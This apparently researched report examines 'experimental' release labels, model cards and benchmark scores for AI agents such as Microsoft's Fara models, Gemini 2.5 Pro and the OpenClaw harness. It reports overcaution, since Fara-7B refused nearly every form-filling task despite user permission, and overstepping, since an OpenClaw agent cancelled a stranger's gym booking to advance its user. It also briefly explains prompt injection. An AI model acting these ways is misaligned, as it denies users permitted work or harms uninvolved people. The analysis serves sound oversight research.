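The advice about sensitive data causes a similar problem, because account workflows generally require a login. Microsoft trained the model to stop before signing in, so a user could take over and type the password. That works for one person at a desk, but a company that wants to run several hundred sessions overnight would have to either disregard the advice or give up its plan.

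The Fara-7B model card gives the acceptable use policy as "N/A", but a few paragraphs later Microsoft says it trained the model to refuse tasks that violate "usage policy". The phrase probably refers to Microsoft's Responsible AI Policy, which the company cited in the launch post as the basis for the refusals. Such a policy can guide training without binding the people who download the model. It can still affect them, because the refusal categories include medical, legal and financial advice or approvals. For example, a clinic has permission to use Fara-7B for its paperwork, but the model may refuse some of those tasks.

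A deployer who reads only the card also misses some of the safety evidence. The launch post reports that Fara-7B refused 82% of 111 harmful tasks. The card gives no refusal rate, and it links to AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, without giving a score. Both documents describe Microsoft's red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, but only the post includes prompt injection. In prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking, instructions hidden in a web page or email make an agent act for an attacker. This may be the most important test on the list for a model that reads web pages.

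### What changed with Fara1.5

The next generation, Fara1.5, came out in May 2026 in sizes of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The post *Fara1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues) announced on 22 July that the weights were publicly available under the MIT licence, but still described the family as a "research preview". The technical report *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used "experimental preview" in one section and "research preview" in another. Microsoft's catalogue entry *Fara1.5-9B* gives the lifecycle stage as "Preview". There is little sign that Microsoft intended any difference between the three terms.

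Microsoft was more confident on a promotional page, where it described the family as small enough to "ship close to the user" and said the largest model scored over 90% on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. The technical report gives 72.3%. The larger figure may be a mix-up with another benchmark, WebVoyager, on which the model scored 89.3%.

The card for the 27-billion-parameter model circulates in more than one version. Hugging Face's *Fara1.5-27B*, a copy that another user uploaded, contains none of the three labels. It handles commercial use better than the Fara-7B card, which discourages such use in general terms. The newer card lists commercial or production use "without additional testing and safeguards" as out of scope, which gives a company a condition it could meet. Microsoft does not specify which tests or safeguards would be enough.

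The same copy recommends MagenticLite, Microsoft's harness for the model, for "both research and production". The two statements are compatible if a company does its own testing and then runs the model in MagenticLite, but a hurried reader could mistake the recommendation for approval. The copy on a hosting company's site, FriendliAI's *Fara1.5-27B* (2026), also recommends MagenticLite, as the safest way to run the model, but lacks both the phrase about research and production and the instruction to use the model only with Microsoft's harnesses. The copies may date from different weeks, but two companies could still download the same weights and receive different instructions.

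Several parts of the card became more useful. Microsoft now states that anyone who integrates the model directly is responsible for the sandbox, the list of permitted sites, the monitoring and the means of stopping the agent. It also puts decisions about housing, employment and credit out of scope, and names specific failures, such as an early misclick that leads to further errors or a false memory of an earlier screenshot. The contradiction over the usage policy is also gone, because the new card has neither an acceptable use policy entry nor a reference to a usage policy.

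The most important change is that Fara1.5 completes critical steps, such as the final step of a payment, once the user has approved them. Awadallah and colleagues explain that Microsoft trained the earlier model, Fara-7B, never to go past such a point. A mistake by Fara-7B would typically leave the wrong item in a shopping basket, but with Fara1.5 the customer may already have paid for it. Microsoft labelled both models a "research preview", so a company that relied on the label would not have known that the possible losses had grown.

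The new card still lists the subjects of safety testing without results. It includes prompt injection among the known risks but not among the subjects tested. The technical report does give one result. All three models refused all 111 harmful tasks in a set that Fara-7B had failed to refuse about a fifth of the time. However, Microsoft had trained the new models on reworded versions of those tasks, written by another model, so the perfect score is weak evidence about how they handle other kinds of harmful requests.

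### What 500 model cards contain

Microsoft's cards are fairly detailed by the standards of the field. Chae and colleagues sampled 500 popular models and found that 498 (99.6%) had a card of some kind and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields. They often found the safety information buried in general text.

The study measured the cards' content by searching for keywords in 12 categories from a risk profile by NIST, the American standards agency. The three most common categories were information security, with at least one keyword in 288 models' documentation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with 256; and harmful bias, with 183.

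These counts should be read with caution because many of the keywords are ordinary technical words. "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and weapons risks. "Environment" counts towards environmental impact, although in writing about agents it usually means the software an agent acts in. "Synthetic" counts towards obscene or abusive content, presumably because of faked images. A sentence saying that a developer used synthetic data to improve a model's capabilities in new environments would therefore count towards four safety categories without mentioning safety. The Fara-7B card would count towards environmental impact because of a keyword in its installation instructions.

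The search also misses relevant material because its list of terms omits "jailbreak", "injection", "sandbox" and "refuse". It would not count a warning to run an agent only in a sandbox because web pages may contain prompt injections. The 75.2% figure probably rests on a similar search. If so, it is better read as the share of cards that use some safety vocabulary. The share with information a deployer could act on is likely to be lower.

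Chae and colleagues also tested whether popular models have fuller documentation. They plotted each model's keyword count against its downloads and fitted several kinds of curve. Every curve had an R² below 0.01, meaning that downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts.

The result gives a deployer no reason to treat a high download count as a sign of good documentation. It doesn't rule out a relationship, because a crude keyword count would understate any real one and the sample contains only popular models. The developer's identity is a better guide. When the researchers grouped cards by the similarity of their text, cards from the same developer mostly fell into the same group. Meta's and Google's cards used many of the keywords, while Qwen's used few. Companies seem to reuse their own templates, so the sample contains far fewer than 500 independent decisions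 about what to disclose.

Their criticism of the cards' substance does not depend on the counts. They object to safety sections that give general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", but no account of what the developer tested or when the safeguards failed. They also describe a "hidden heritage" problem, where a model has learned from another model that its card does not name. Fara1.5 is an example. The card for its largest version names Qwen3.5-27B as the base and credits the training data to Microsoft's "multi-agent pipeline". Microsoft explains in its blog post and technical report, but not in the card, that Fara1.5 learned by imitating how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 carried out tasks. A deployer who found an odd behaviour in Fara1.5 would not know from the card to check whether GPT-5.4 did the same.

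### What a usable label would contain

To help a company decide whether to approve a model, a label would have to include the tasks the developer tested, the harness used, the attacks tried, and the date support ends. A hypothetical entry might read: "Tested on hotel bookings at 40 English-language sites, in harness version 2.1; 6 of 200 hijacking attempts succeeded; security fixes until June 2027." A company that wanted to process insurance claims in a different harness would then know that almost none of the testing applied.

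Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card to accompany the model card. The developer would use it to record the model's origins, safety training methods, safety test results and known failures. The table compares their template and Microsoft's documents for Fara1.5 against the four questions.

| Question | Fara1.5 documents | Proposed safety card |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for what? | Web tasks in public benchmarks and Microsoft's own tests | Intended uses and tests for harmful output, but not general performance |
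| Under which harness? | Remote browsers for benchmarks, MagenticLite for deployment | Boxes for the model's tools, with no entry for the harness |
| Against which attacks? | Subjects in the card, some results in the technical report | Jailbreak success rate and the most effective method |
| Supported until when? | No date | Next review date and a safety contact |

The template is strongest on a model's origins. A developer would have to name any model that produced training examples, even if it copied none of that model's weights, so Microsoft would have had to list GPT-5.4. The template also has a question about how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards by further training. This matters for open weights, and few developers would volunteer it. Developers can also tick a box to admit that they have not evaluated agentic use, which would be more informative to a deployer than most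 current warnings.

The template fits agents less well in other respects. Its detailed checks mostly concern harmful text, such as medical advice or self-harm content. If an agent books the wrong dates, the error could go unrecorded, because it isn't harmful text and the template excludes performance benchmarks unrelated to safety. The section on jailbreaks and prompt injection covers tricks a user might type (role-play, coded text and translation) but has no entry for instructions in a page the agent is reading.

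The missing harness entry also matters because the Fara1.5 benchmarks were run without a real user. Whenever the model asked a question, the test software sent a fixed reply telling it to continue without inventing information or crossing a critical point. Microsoft recommends that customers run the model with a person watching and answering. The benchmark results may well carry over to that setting, but a deployer needs to know about the difference before assuming that they do.

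Chae and colleagues make numerical safety benchmarks optional because they consider a model's origins more informative. That may be right for a researcher tracing the source of a behaviour, but a company deciding whether to let an agent spend money probably has more use for a failure rate. The company would learn little from a tick beside "resists instruction-override prompts" unless the developer also gave the number of attempts and successes.

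They suggest outside audits and checks by the hosting platforms, because developers would fill in the cards themselves and have an interest in looking good. They also anticipate the objection that long disclosures can go unread, as privacy notices do, and reply that the readers here are technically skilled. That is true of many adapters and hosts but less so of a small business that installs a ready-made agent. Their template runs to several pages of boxes, whereas the four answers would fit at the top of an ordinary model card. A developer who doesn't want to maintain a free model could fill in the last one with "no support".

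## How labels change what people expect and do

An "experimental" label protects people only if it changes what a deployer does. A company that took the label seriously might test the agent for longer, give it fewer permissions or wait for a later version. No known experiment compares deployers who saw such a label on an agent model with deployers who did not. The closest evidence comes from warnings on chatbots and version numbers in ordinary software. For two AI releases, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the agent harness OpenClaw, there is also a record of what the developer said and what followed.

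### Experiments on warnings

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no warning, and three groups each saw a different banner throughout the conversation. The mildest banner stated only that the chatbot was AI. The next warned that it might agree with users "even when you are wrong", and the most severe added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

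The researchers measured effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. The mildest banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. The middle one lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18, their trust in its performance by 0.11 and their willingness to use it again by 0.15. But it did little to change how sure people were that they were in the right, and did not reliably make them more willing to make amends.

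Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see an AI system without reducing its influence, but the evidence for the second claim is weaker. They set 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest and count a warning as ineffective only if the 95% confidence interval rules out a benefit that large. For people's belief that they were in the right, the interval extends to a reduction of 0.19 with the middle banner and 0.20 with the severe one, so a modest benefit is still possible. The estimated reductions, 0.08 and 0.09, are also close to the 0.11 drop in performance trust that the researchers treat as real.

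Even on a generous reading, a warning that stayed on the screen had a small effect. A release label may have less, because a deployer might see it once on a download page and the deployer's customers might never see it. "Experimental" also resembles the mildest banner more than the others, since it gives a status without naming a particular failure. But a company has more time than a person in the middle of a chat and, unlike the participants, may have a rule that sends anything "experimental" to a review committee.

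Warnings seem to work better when people can act on them easily. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in false content and the sharing of it. A reader who learns that a particular claim is false can disregard it. A deployer who learns that an agent often misreads dates can add a check on dates, but one who sees only the label "experimental" doesn't know which check to add.

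Labels meant to reassure people have had mixed results too. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a paper on AI labelling, describes one experiment in which a trust label increased users' trust and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, in which one did not. Wischnewski's team suggested that labels matter most for systems that people already find moderately trustworthy. If the same is true of maturity labels, "experimental" might sway a company that is undecided about an agent but have little effect on one whose managers have already seen an impressive demonstration.

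A developer that calls a model "experimental" while millions of people use it every day may weaken the term further by teaching deployers to ignore it. Nobody has tested this for release labels, but *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, found that users' trust was fragile when labels were wrong.

### Software packages numbered below 1.0

Programmers have used version numbers as maturity labels for decades. Under semantic versioning, a widely used convention, release 0.5.1 is still in initial development and anything about it may change. A release at 1.0.0 or above is supposed to be stable. In *Lost in Zero Space*, Decan and Mens (2021) examined whether this distinction affects which packages programmers build on. They used data up to the end of 2019 on about 1.6 million packages in four registries, the services programmers install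 reusable code from.

| Registry and language | Share of all packages below 1.0 | Share of packages with dependents that are below 1.0 | Share of dependent packages that rely on at least one below 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo (Rust) | 92.4% | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 75.8% | 29.5% | 22.4% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 42.5% | 38.5% | 43.5% |
| Packagist (PHP) | about 28% | 19.2% | 13.4% |

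In Cargo, nearly nine in ten packages that need another package to run relied on at least one whose own developer had given it a version number marking it as unfinished. Programmers seem to consider this risky. When Decan and Mens polled about a hundred people on social media, 64% said they would refuse to depend on such a package, do so only without an alternative, or check it first.

Among packages with at least one dependent, Decan and Mens found a negligible difference in the number of dependents between mature packages (version 1.0 or later) and immature ones. The median was one for both groups. Cliff's delta was between 0.07 and 0.11. This is the chance that a random mature package has more dependents than a random immature one, minus the chance that it has fewer, so zero would mean no difference. The averages differed more, at 2.1 to 4.6 for immature packages and 6.9 to 10.7 for mature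 ones, probably because a few extremely popular packages had passed 1.0.

That comparison leaves out packages that nobody depends on. Including them shows that programmers used immature packages less, though how much less varied greatly between communities. The first two columns of figures show that a mature package in RubyGems was roughly seven times as likely as an immature one to have any dependents. The ratio was about 1.6 in Cargo and Packagist and 1.2 in npm. Caution may not be the reason, since many packages below 1.0 must be hobby projects that few people would have chosen whatever their version number.

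Version numbers are also a poor guide to maturity. In April 2014, npm changed its tool so that new packages started at 1.0.0 instead of 0.1.0, and by the end of 2019 the share of packages below 1.0 had fallen from 85.5% to 42.5%. Nothing suggests that the code had improved to match. Axios was still below 1.0, although 30,000 other npm packages directly relied on it. In every registry, fewer than one package in ten had ever moved from below 1.0 to 1.0 or above. Decan and Mens believe that most developers stay below 1.0 to keep their freedom to make disruptive changes and to avoid promising reliability. The developer of an agent model could keep the label "experimental" for the same reasons.

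Programmers did treat immature packages more carefully in one respect, but largely because their tools did it for them. When a programmer asks for compatible updates, Cargo and npm automatically install new features and fixes for a mature package, but generally only fixes for one below version 1.0. No similar safeguard applies when a company downloads an "experimental" agent. A harness could provide one, even for users who never noticed the label, for example by requiring a person to approve every purchase for as long as the developer kept the label on the model.

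The study supports a limited conclusion about models, that people will build on something marked as immature if it is useful enough. It is weaker evidence of how much harm follows. A version number below 1.0 mainly warns that the way other programs call the package may change, and a programmer often discovers such a change because a program stops working. An agent's failures may go unnoticed until it has, for example, emailed the wrong customer. Someone deploying an agent therefore has more reason than the programmer to heed the label, and is less likely to find the problem in a quick trial.

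Decan and Mens suggest that programmers should judge an immature package by how many others depend on it. This advice is less useful for agents. Even if a thousand companies have downloaded the same weights, each could run them in a different harness with different permissions, so one company's good experience may not apply to another.

### Google's "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

A label can also change what the developer does. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025 with no model card. The model was closed, so people could use it only through Google's services. The launch post, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), called it the company's "most intelligent AI model". In the Gemini app, it was at first available only to paying subscribers, but that Saturday Google extended it to all free users (9to5Google, *Google is surprisingly rolling out Gemini 2.5 Pro (exp)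 to free users*).

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the technology site TechCrunch that there was no safety report because the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google had already run safety tests but used such releases to put a model out in a limited way and gather feedback. It would publish a model card when the model launched for production. TIME later recounted the explanation.

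This policy would be reasonable for a trial with a few thousand testers, but Google had just opened the model to hundreds of millions of people, saying it wanted to get it into "more people's hands asap". If the tests were complete, Google could have published the results despite the label. It may have worried that a long report would go out of date as the model changed, but a short, dated summary would have avoided that problem. Google eventually published the documents in stages as the label changed.

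| Date in 2025 | Google's label | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental | None |
| 16 April | Preview | Short model card |
| 28 April | Preview | Card expanded with 17 pages on specific evaluations |
| June | Generally available | Longer technical report |

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) tied the release of the full technical report to the model's general availability. In Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, called the card "meager". He said the delay might mean that Google had not finished its testing, or that it had adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached all its users. The expanded version came out on 28 April, over a month after the model became public, and reported "significant", though not yet dangerous,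 improvements in areas that included hacking.

In August 2025, about 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. It accuses Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that the company made in Seoul in May 2024. The letter rejects the label as an excuse, arguing that a developer has deployed a model "in every meaningful sense" if anyone on the internet can use it. A Google spokesperson replied that the company was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). However, Google told TIME that the institute received the model only after its public launch.

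The charge that Google broke its promises is stronger on some points than on others. The Seoul pledge to "publicly report" a model's capabilities and risks, as the press quoted it, sets no deadline, so a late report might satisfy it. Google had also promised to explain whether governments took part in its testing, but it did not answer when reporters asked about this in April. An older pledge, made at the White House in 2023, is even harder to reconcile with an exemption for experimental models, because it covered all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025) in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The parliamentarians' definition of deployment also seems right for safety, since calling a model experimental does not make it less able to help a hacker.

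It is less clear that the label caused the delay. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a research tool, 22 days after release, the same gap as between Google's launch and its first card. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it described as "not a frontier model". Developers evidently delay or omit these reports for other reasons too. Gemini 2.0 Pro, an earlier model, is better evidence of the label's effect. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's list of these documents, has no card for it and states in a footnote that Google released it "as an experimental model only". Under the policy Doshi described, a model needs no card unless it reaches production, however many people use it.

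The same policy would do more damage with open weights. In three weeks, companies could build a model into their products, and the developer would not know whom to send the card to when it appeared.

### OpenClaw and its warnings

OpenClaw is a harness, not a model. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps and sends them to a model such as Claude or DeepSeek. It can then read files, browse the web and run commands. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it under another name in November 2025 and later released it under an MIT licence. By early March 2026 it had about 247,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

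OpenClaw's maintainers warned people more bluntly than most AI companies do. According to Rekt News, they wrote in the project's FAQ that running an agent with such access to a computer was "spicy" and that "there is no 'perfectly secure' setup". *OpenClaw & The Lobster Trap*, a newsletter article, also quotes the second statement. The maintainers later deleted the FAQ. One maintainer, known as Shadow, wrote in the project's chat forum that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for anyone who could not use a command line.

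Many people used it anyway, including freelancers and small businesses that set it up to find sales leads. The Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. In March the Chinese government restricted its use in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks.

Some of the trouble that followed was the kind a warning might prevent. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in an incident database, reports that more than 1,800 installations open to the internet had leaked passwords, access keys and other data. CoClaw's *The OpenClaw Security Nightmare*, an opinion piece that credits the security company Sophos and the magazine CSO, puts the number of publicly reachable installations at between 21,000 and 42,000. A reachable installation has not necessarily leaked anything, which may explain much of the gap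 between the figures. A user who understood the warning and knew how to configure a server could have blocked public access.

Other failures would have affected careful users too. Researchers at DepthFirst found a flaw in the software in late January, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026). According to CoClaw, what is apparently the same flaw let an attacker run code on a victim's machine after a single click. Attackers also uploaded harmful add-ons to OpenClaw's public library. CoClaw counts 341, including 335 from one coordinated campaign. The statement that no set-up is perfectly secure would not have helped users tell which add-ons were malicious.

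Even a clear label informs only the person who installs the software, and some of the people affected by agents never chose to use one. Willison (2026) reproduces a message from August in which an OpenClaw agent told its user that a gym's booking system allowed it to cancel other people's reservations. It had tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of a waiting list, which moved the user from fourth to third. The person who lost the place had not seen a warning or agreed to a licence.

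The incidents alone can't establish SecurityWeek's conclusion that "too few users are really listening", though it may be true. People who read the warnings and stayed away don't show up in the incidents, and nobody knows how many people with exposed installations had read them. Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that the documentation did try to alert users, but that most were unlikely to fully understand the problems. On this account, the warnings failed because users lacked the knowledge to act on them, not because users were reckless.

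OpenClaw's installer probably made the warnings less effective too. *Who is OpenClaw for?*, a programmer's blog post, points out that a single line of text starts a friendly, guided installation, but running the software safely takes experience with servers. Someone who finishes the guided steps may reasonably assume setup is complete. Version 2.0, released in August, made installation even easier but left the sandbox off by default. Turning it on by default would have given some protection to every new user, including those who did not read the warnings.

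### What happens to a label in the press

Many people first learn of a model from a news story, and these stories sometimes omit or change the model's label. 9to5Google kept "(exp)" in its headline about Gemini 2.5 Pro and explained that the model was still in an experimental phase. Nolan and Kahn did not use the word "experimental" in their first article on the missing model card. Kahn and Nolan, and later Nolan alone, wrote that Google had first released the model as a "preview", although its label on launch day was "experimental".

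The difference is small for most readers but could matter to a deployer, because Google now allows previews in production. These reporters were writing about a missing safety report, and the exact stage of the release was a side issue.

Google at least put the word in the model's name, where reporters or catalogues were likely to copy it. Microsoft left it out of both Fara-7B's name and its model card, so a news story or product listing that gave only the name, size and licence would unintentionally omit the warning. Almost every description of an open model includes the licence, so readers would learn that the MIT licence lets companies use Fara-7B commercially, but not that Microsoft advised against doing so.

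### A warning or an excuse

An "experimental" label could make careful deployers more cautious. It could also let the developer publish less, test less or delay fixes, on the grounds that nobody should have relied on the model yet. The first effect is on deployers and the second is on the developer, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

A site that hosts models could run a trial to measure the first. Half of the companies that visit a model's page would see a small, truthful label, and the other half would see the same label in a prominent box that they had to acknowledge. After three months, researchers would compare what each group had let the agent do, whether they had used a sandbox and how often a person had to approve its actions. If the groups had made the same choices, a more prominent label would be of little use as a warning.

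Existing releases allow rougher comparisons. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from "experimental" to "preview", the model was essentially the same, according to PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. A jump in business use after the change would still be weak evidence that the first label had held companies back, because Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro* also introduced paid access with higher usage limits, which would have attracted businesses under any label. Microsoft's catalogue may allow a better comparison, since its label for gpt-oss-120b has depended on the host, though researchers would still have to account for differences in price and speed between hosts.

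Researchers could look for evidence of the second effect in developers' own records. They could compare models of similar ability and reach from one company, and check whether those labelled "experimental" got their model cards later or with fewer test results, and whether the label was removed as use grew. Gemini 2.0 Pro had no model card, which suggests that the label can serve as an excuse for not publishing one. But Microsoft called Fara-7B experimental and still published a model card and a refusal rate. Two models are too few to show which is typical.

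A label could work as a warning and still leave people worse off. Suppose, using invented figures, that an "experimental" label leads a fifth of companies not to deploy an agent, but the developer also uses the label to justify withholding test results, which makes serious failures a third more likely at each remaining company. Total failures would then rise by about 7% (0.8 × 4/3 ≈ 1.07), and all of the extra harm would come from the missing results. A developer could publish the results on the first day and still keep the label, along with the caution it encourages.

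## Why a benchmark score does not show readiness for production

When developers do publish test results, they usually lead with an average success rate on a benchmark, such as Fara-7B's 73.5% on WebVoyager. A company that wants an agent to book hotels every night needs to know how often it completes that kind of booking, whether it would succeed again tomorrow, and what happens when it fails. The published figures provide less of this information than they seem to.

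### Ways to count success

Suppose a tester runs an agent K times on each of T tasks. Write p̂ₜ for the share of the K runs in which the agent succeeds at task t. Then

average success = (p̂₁ + p̂₂ + … + p̂_T) / T.

Two other measures concern repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k is the chance of success in all k. If an agent has a chance p of completing a task, and the tries are independent, then

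pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ.

For a whole benchmark, the tester calculates pass@k and pass^k for each task and averages the results. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can run an agent five times and keep whichever attempt works, while pass^k is more useful to a booking service, whose customers each get one attempt. Microsoft Research reported pass@k for Fara-7B as a guide to how much further training might improve the model, and noted that the measure was "not representative of a real system".

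Testers can also count success by the method or by the result, and Microsoft's own benchmark, WebTailBench v1.5, does both. For process success, an AI judge scores the agent's steps against a list of criteria and passes any run that earns at least 0.8 of the points. Outcome success also requires the final result to be correct. In an example from Awadallah and colleagues, the task was to find five chemistry research jobs in Madison, Wisconsin that were still open to early applicants. Fara1.5-9B scored 0.94 for process but failed on outcome because one of the jobs was in Verona, a different town. That error might not matter to a job seeker, but few companies would count a run as successful if an agent paying five suppliers sent one payment to the wrong account.

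### What the arithmetic implies

Fara-7B completed 73.5% of WebVoyager tasks, taking about 16 steps per task. If every step has to go right and errors are independent, its success rate per step is the sixteenth root of 0.735, or about 98.1%, which is roughly one mistake every fifty steps. At the same rate, it would complete only about 46% of 40-step tasks (0.981⁴⁰).

On the original version of WebTailBench, Fara-7B averaged 41 actions per task and succeeded 38.4% of the time, somewhat below the calculated 46%. This is only a rough check on the calculation, since the tasks and the judge were different.

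The assumption of independence fails in several ways. An agent can often undo a wrong click, so not every error ruins the task, but one error can also lead to more. Microsoft Research saw this in the system it used to generate Fara-7B's training data. It discarded up to 25% of completed runs on multi-item shopping lists because the agent kept repeating itself, compared with 7.5% for single items. Failure also makes runs longer, because a stuck agent may continue until it reaches the limit of 100 steps. Run length varies widely too, with an average of 16 steps and a standard deviation of 21. The 46% is therefore a good reason not to assume that a score on short tasks will carry over to long ones, but it is not a forecast.

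Repeating a task also makes at least one failure more likely. Fara1.5-9B scored 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web. If an agent has a 63.4% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, it has about a 10% chance of completing it five times in a row (0.634⁵) and a 99% chance of completing it at least once in five attempts.

However, 63.4% is an average over 300 tasks, and the chance of success on any one task may be very different. Two hypothetical agents with the same average illustrate the extremes.

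| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 63.4% chance on every task | 63.4% | 99% | 10% |
| Always completes 63.4% of the tasks and never the rest | 63.4% | 63.4% | 63.4% |

Any real agent with this average falls somewhere between the two, as long as repeated runs of a task are independent. They may not be, because if a website starts blocking automated visitors, for example, all five attempts will fail. A company with one repetitive task would soon find out whether the second agent could do it. The first agent is more dangerous because it would probably pass a demonstration and then fail a customer.

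The Fara1.5 models seem to lie between these extremes. They solved more tasks when given extra attempts, so they were not fully consistent, but even the largest model failed a substantial share of WebTailBench tasks on all three attempts.

### The Fara models on four tests

Microsoft tested both generations on live websites and on simulated ones. All the figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Who grades it | Fara-7B | Fara1.5-9B |
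|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Tasks on popular live sites, such as Apple and GitHub | OpenAI's GPT-4o | 73.5 | 86.6 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 tasks on 136 popular live sites | OpenAI's o4-mini | 34.1 | 63.4 |
| WebTailBench v1.5, process | Less common tasks, such as job applications and comparing prices across sites | GPT-5.2 and o4-mini | 48.8 | 64.5 |
| WebTailBench v1.5, outcome | The same tasks, with a correct final result | GPT-5.2 and o4-mini | 24.1 | 32.3 |
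| Simulated sites | Tasks that would normally require a login, such as email and calendars | An AI judge with access to the correct answer or the database changes | 18.8 | 71.8 |

The measured performance of the newer model, Fara1.5-9B, depends heavily on the test. It fails about one task in seven on WebVoyager and about two in three on WebTailBench. Its 95% confidence intervals are ±2.0 points on WebVoyager, ±4.3 on Online-Mind2Web and ±2.8 for outcomes on WebTailBench. These intervals reflect only the noise within each test, and the differences between tests are much larger.

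None of the three live benchmarks closely resembles ordinary commercial use. Microsoft Research points out that about a quarter of the instructions in Online-Mind2Web only ask the agent to "browse", "find" or "view" something. WebTailBench has more practical tasks, but its revised version counts a run as successful if the agent properly stops at a critical point, so a successful run may end with a full basket and no purchase. Microsoft also removed about 48 impossible tasks from WebVoyager, and when a connection failed during the Fara-7B tests, it restarted the task up to five times. Both choices make sense for comparing models, but a customer would experience a dropped connection as a delay or a failed booking.

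The simulated sites come closest to office work. Microsoft built six of them, each with its own database, so it could check whether the agent had made the intended change and no others. This is firmer evidence than a judge's reading of screenshots. But Microsoft had trained Fara1.5-9B on other tasks in the same six sites, and Fara-7B only on the open web. A company's internal booking system would be new to both models, so Fara1.5-9B might score well below 71.8% there. The company could narrow the gap by training the model on a copy of its system. When Awadallah and colleagues trained a model on replicas of four live websites, its success rate on the real sites rose from 73.4% to 83.4%.

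In a separate test, the user gave the agent all the information needed to complete online forms and permission to submit them. Fara-7B scored 0% because it refused nearly every form as a privacy risk. A company that chose it for form-filling because of its WebVoyager score would have had to start again.

### The effect of the grader and the harness

AI judges make mistakes, and these seem to have inflated Fara-7B's score. Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for automated agents, had people grade the model's WebVoyager runs and got a score of 62% instead of 73.5%. With the lower score, the success rate per step falls to 97.1%, and the estimated success rate for a 40-step task falls from 46% to 30%. The other models Browserbase graded also scored lower with human grading.

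Microsoft Research also compared people's judgements with those of the AI system that had checked its training data. The system passed 16.7% of the runs that people considered failures. If a benchmark's judge passed failed runs at the same rate, an agent that failed every task would still score about 17%.

Fara-7B's score on WebTailBench fell from 38.4% to 24.1% for outcomes after Microsoft updated 270 tasks and changed the grading, although the model's weights had not changed. An agent built on GPT-5 fell by a similar amount, from 60.4% to 45.1%, which suggests that the new version of the benchmark is stricter.

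Coding benchmarks have the same problem. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, then ran its own tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark.

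| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 11.8 |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 19.0 |

One explanation for the wider gap on PortBench is that developers can train on public tasks, deliberately or by accident, but not on private ones. GLM-5.2 may also just be worse at PortBench's tasks, in which the agent rewrites a whole command-line tool in another programming language, than at those in SWE-Bench Verified, in which it fixes a reported problem in existing code. PortBench scores are also the share of hidden tests that the rewritten program passes rather than the usual success rate, and a program that passes 80% of its tests may still be unusable.

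CAISI's figures also depend on how it runs the tests. It says its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the instructions, harness and limit on tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores on other benchmarks, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

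Changing the harness sometimes has little effect on a score. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 scored 81.0% with one harness and 82.7% with another on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Changing the edition of the test had a far larger effect. GLM-5.2 scored 4.6% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, while its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 88.2% on version 2.1 and 28.3% on version 3.0. Version 2.1 had become so easy that it no longer clearly separated the two models.

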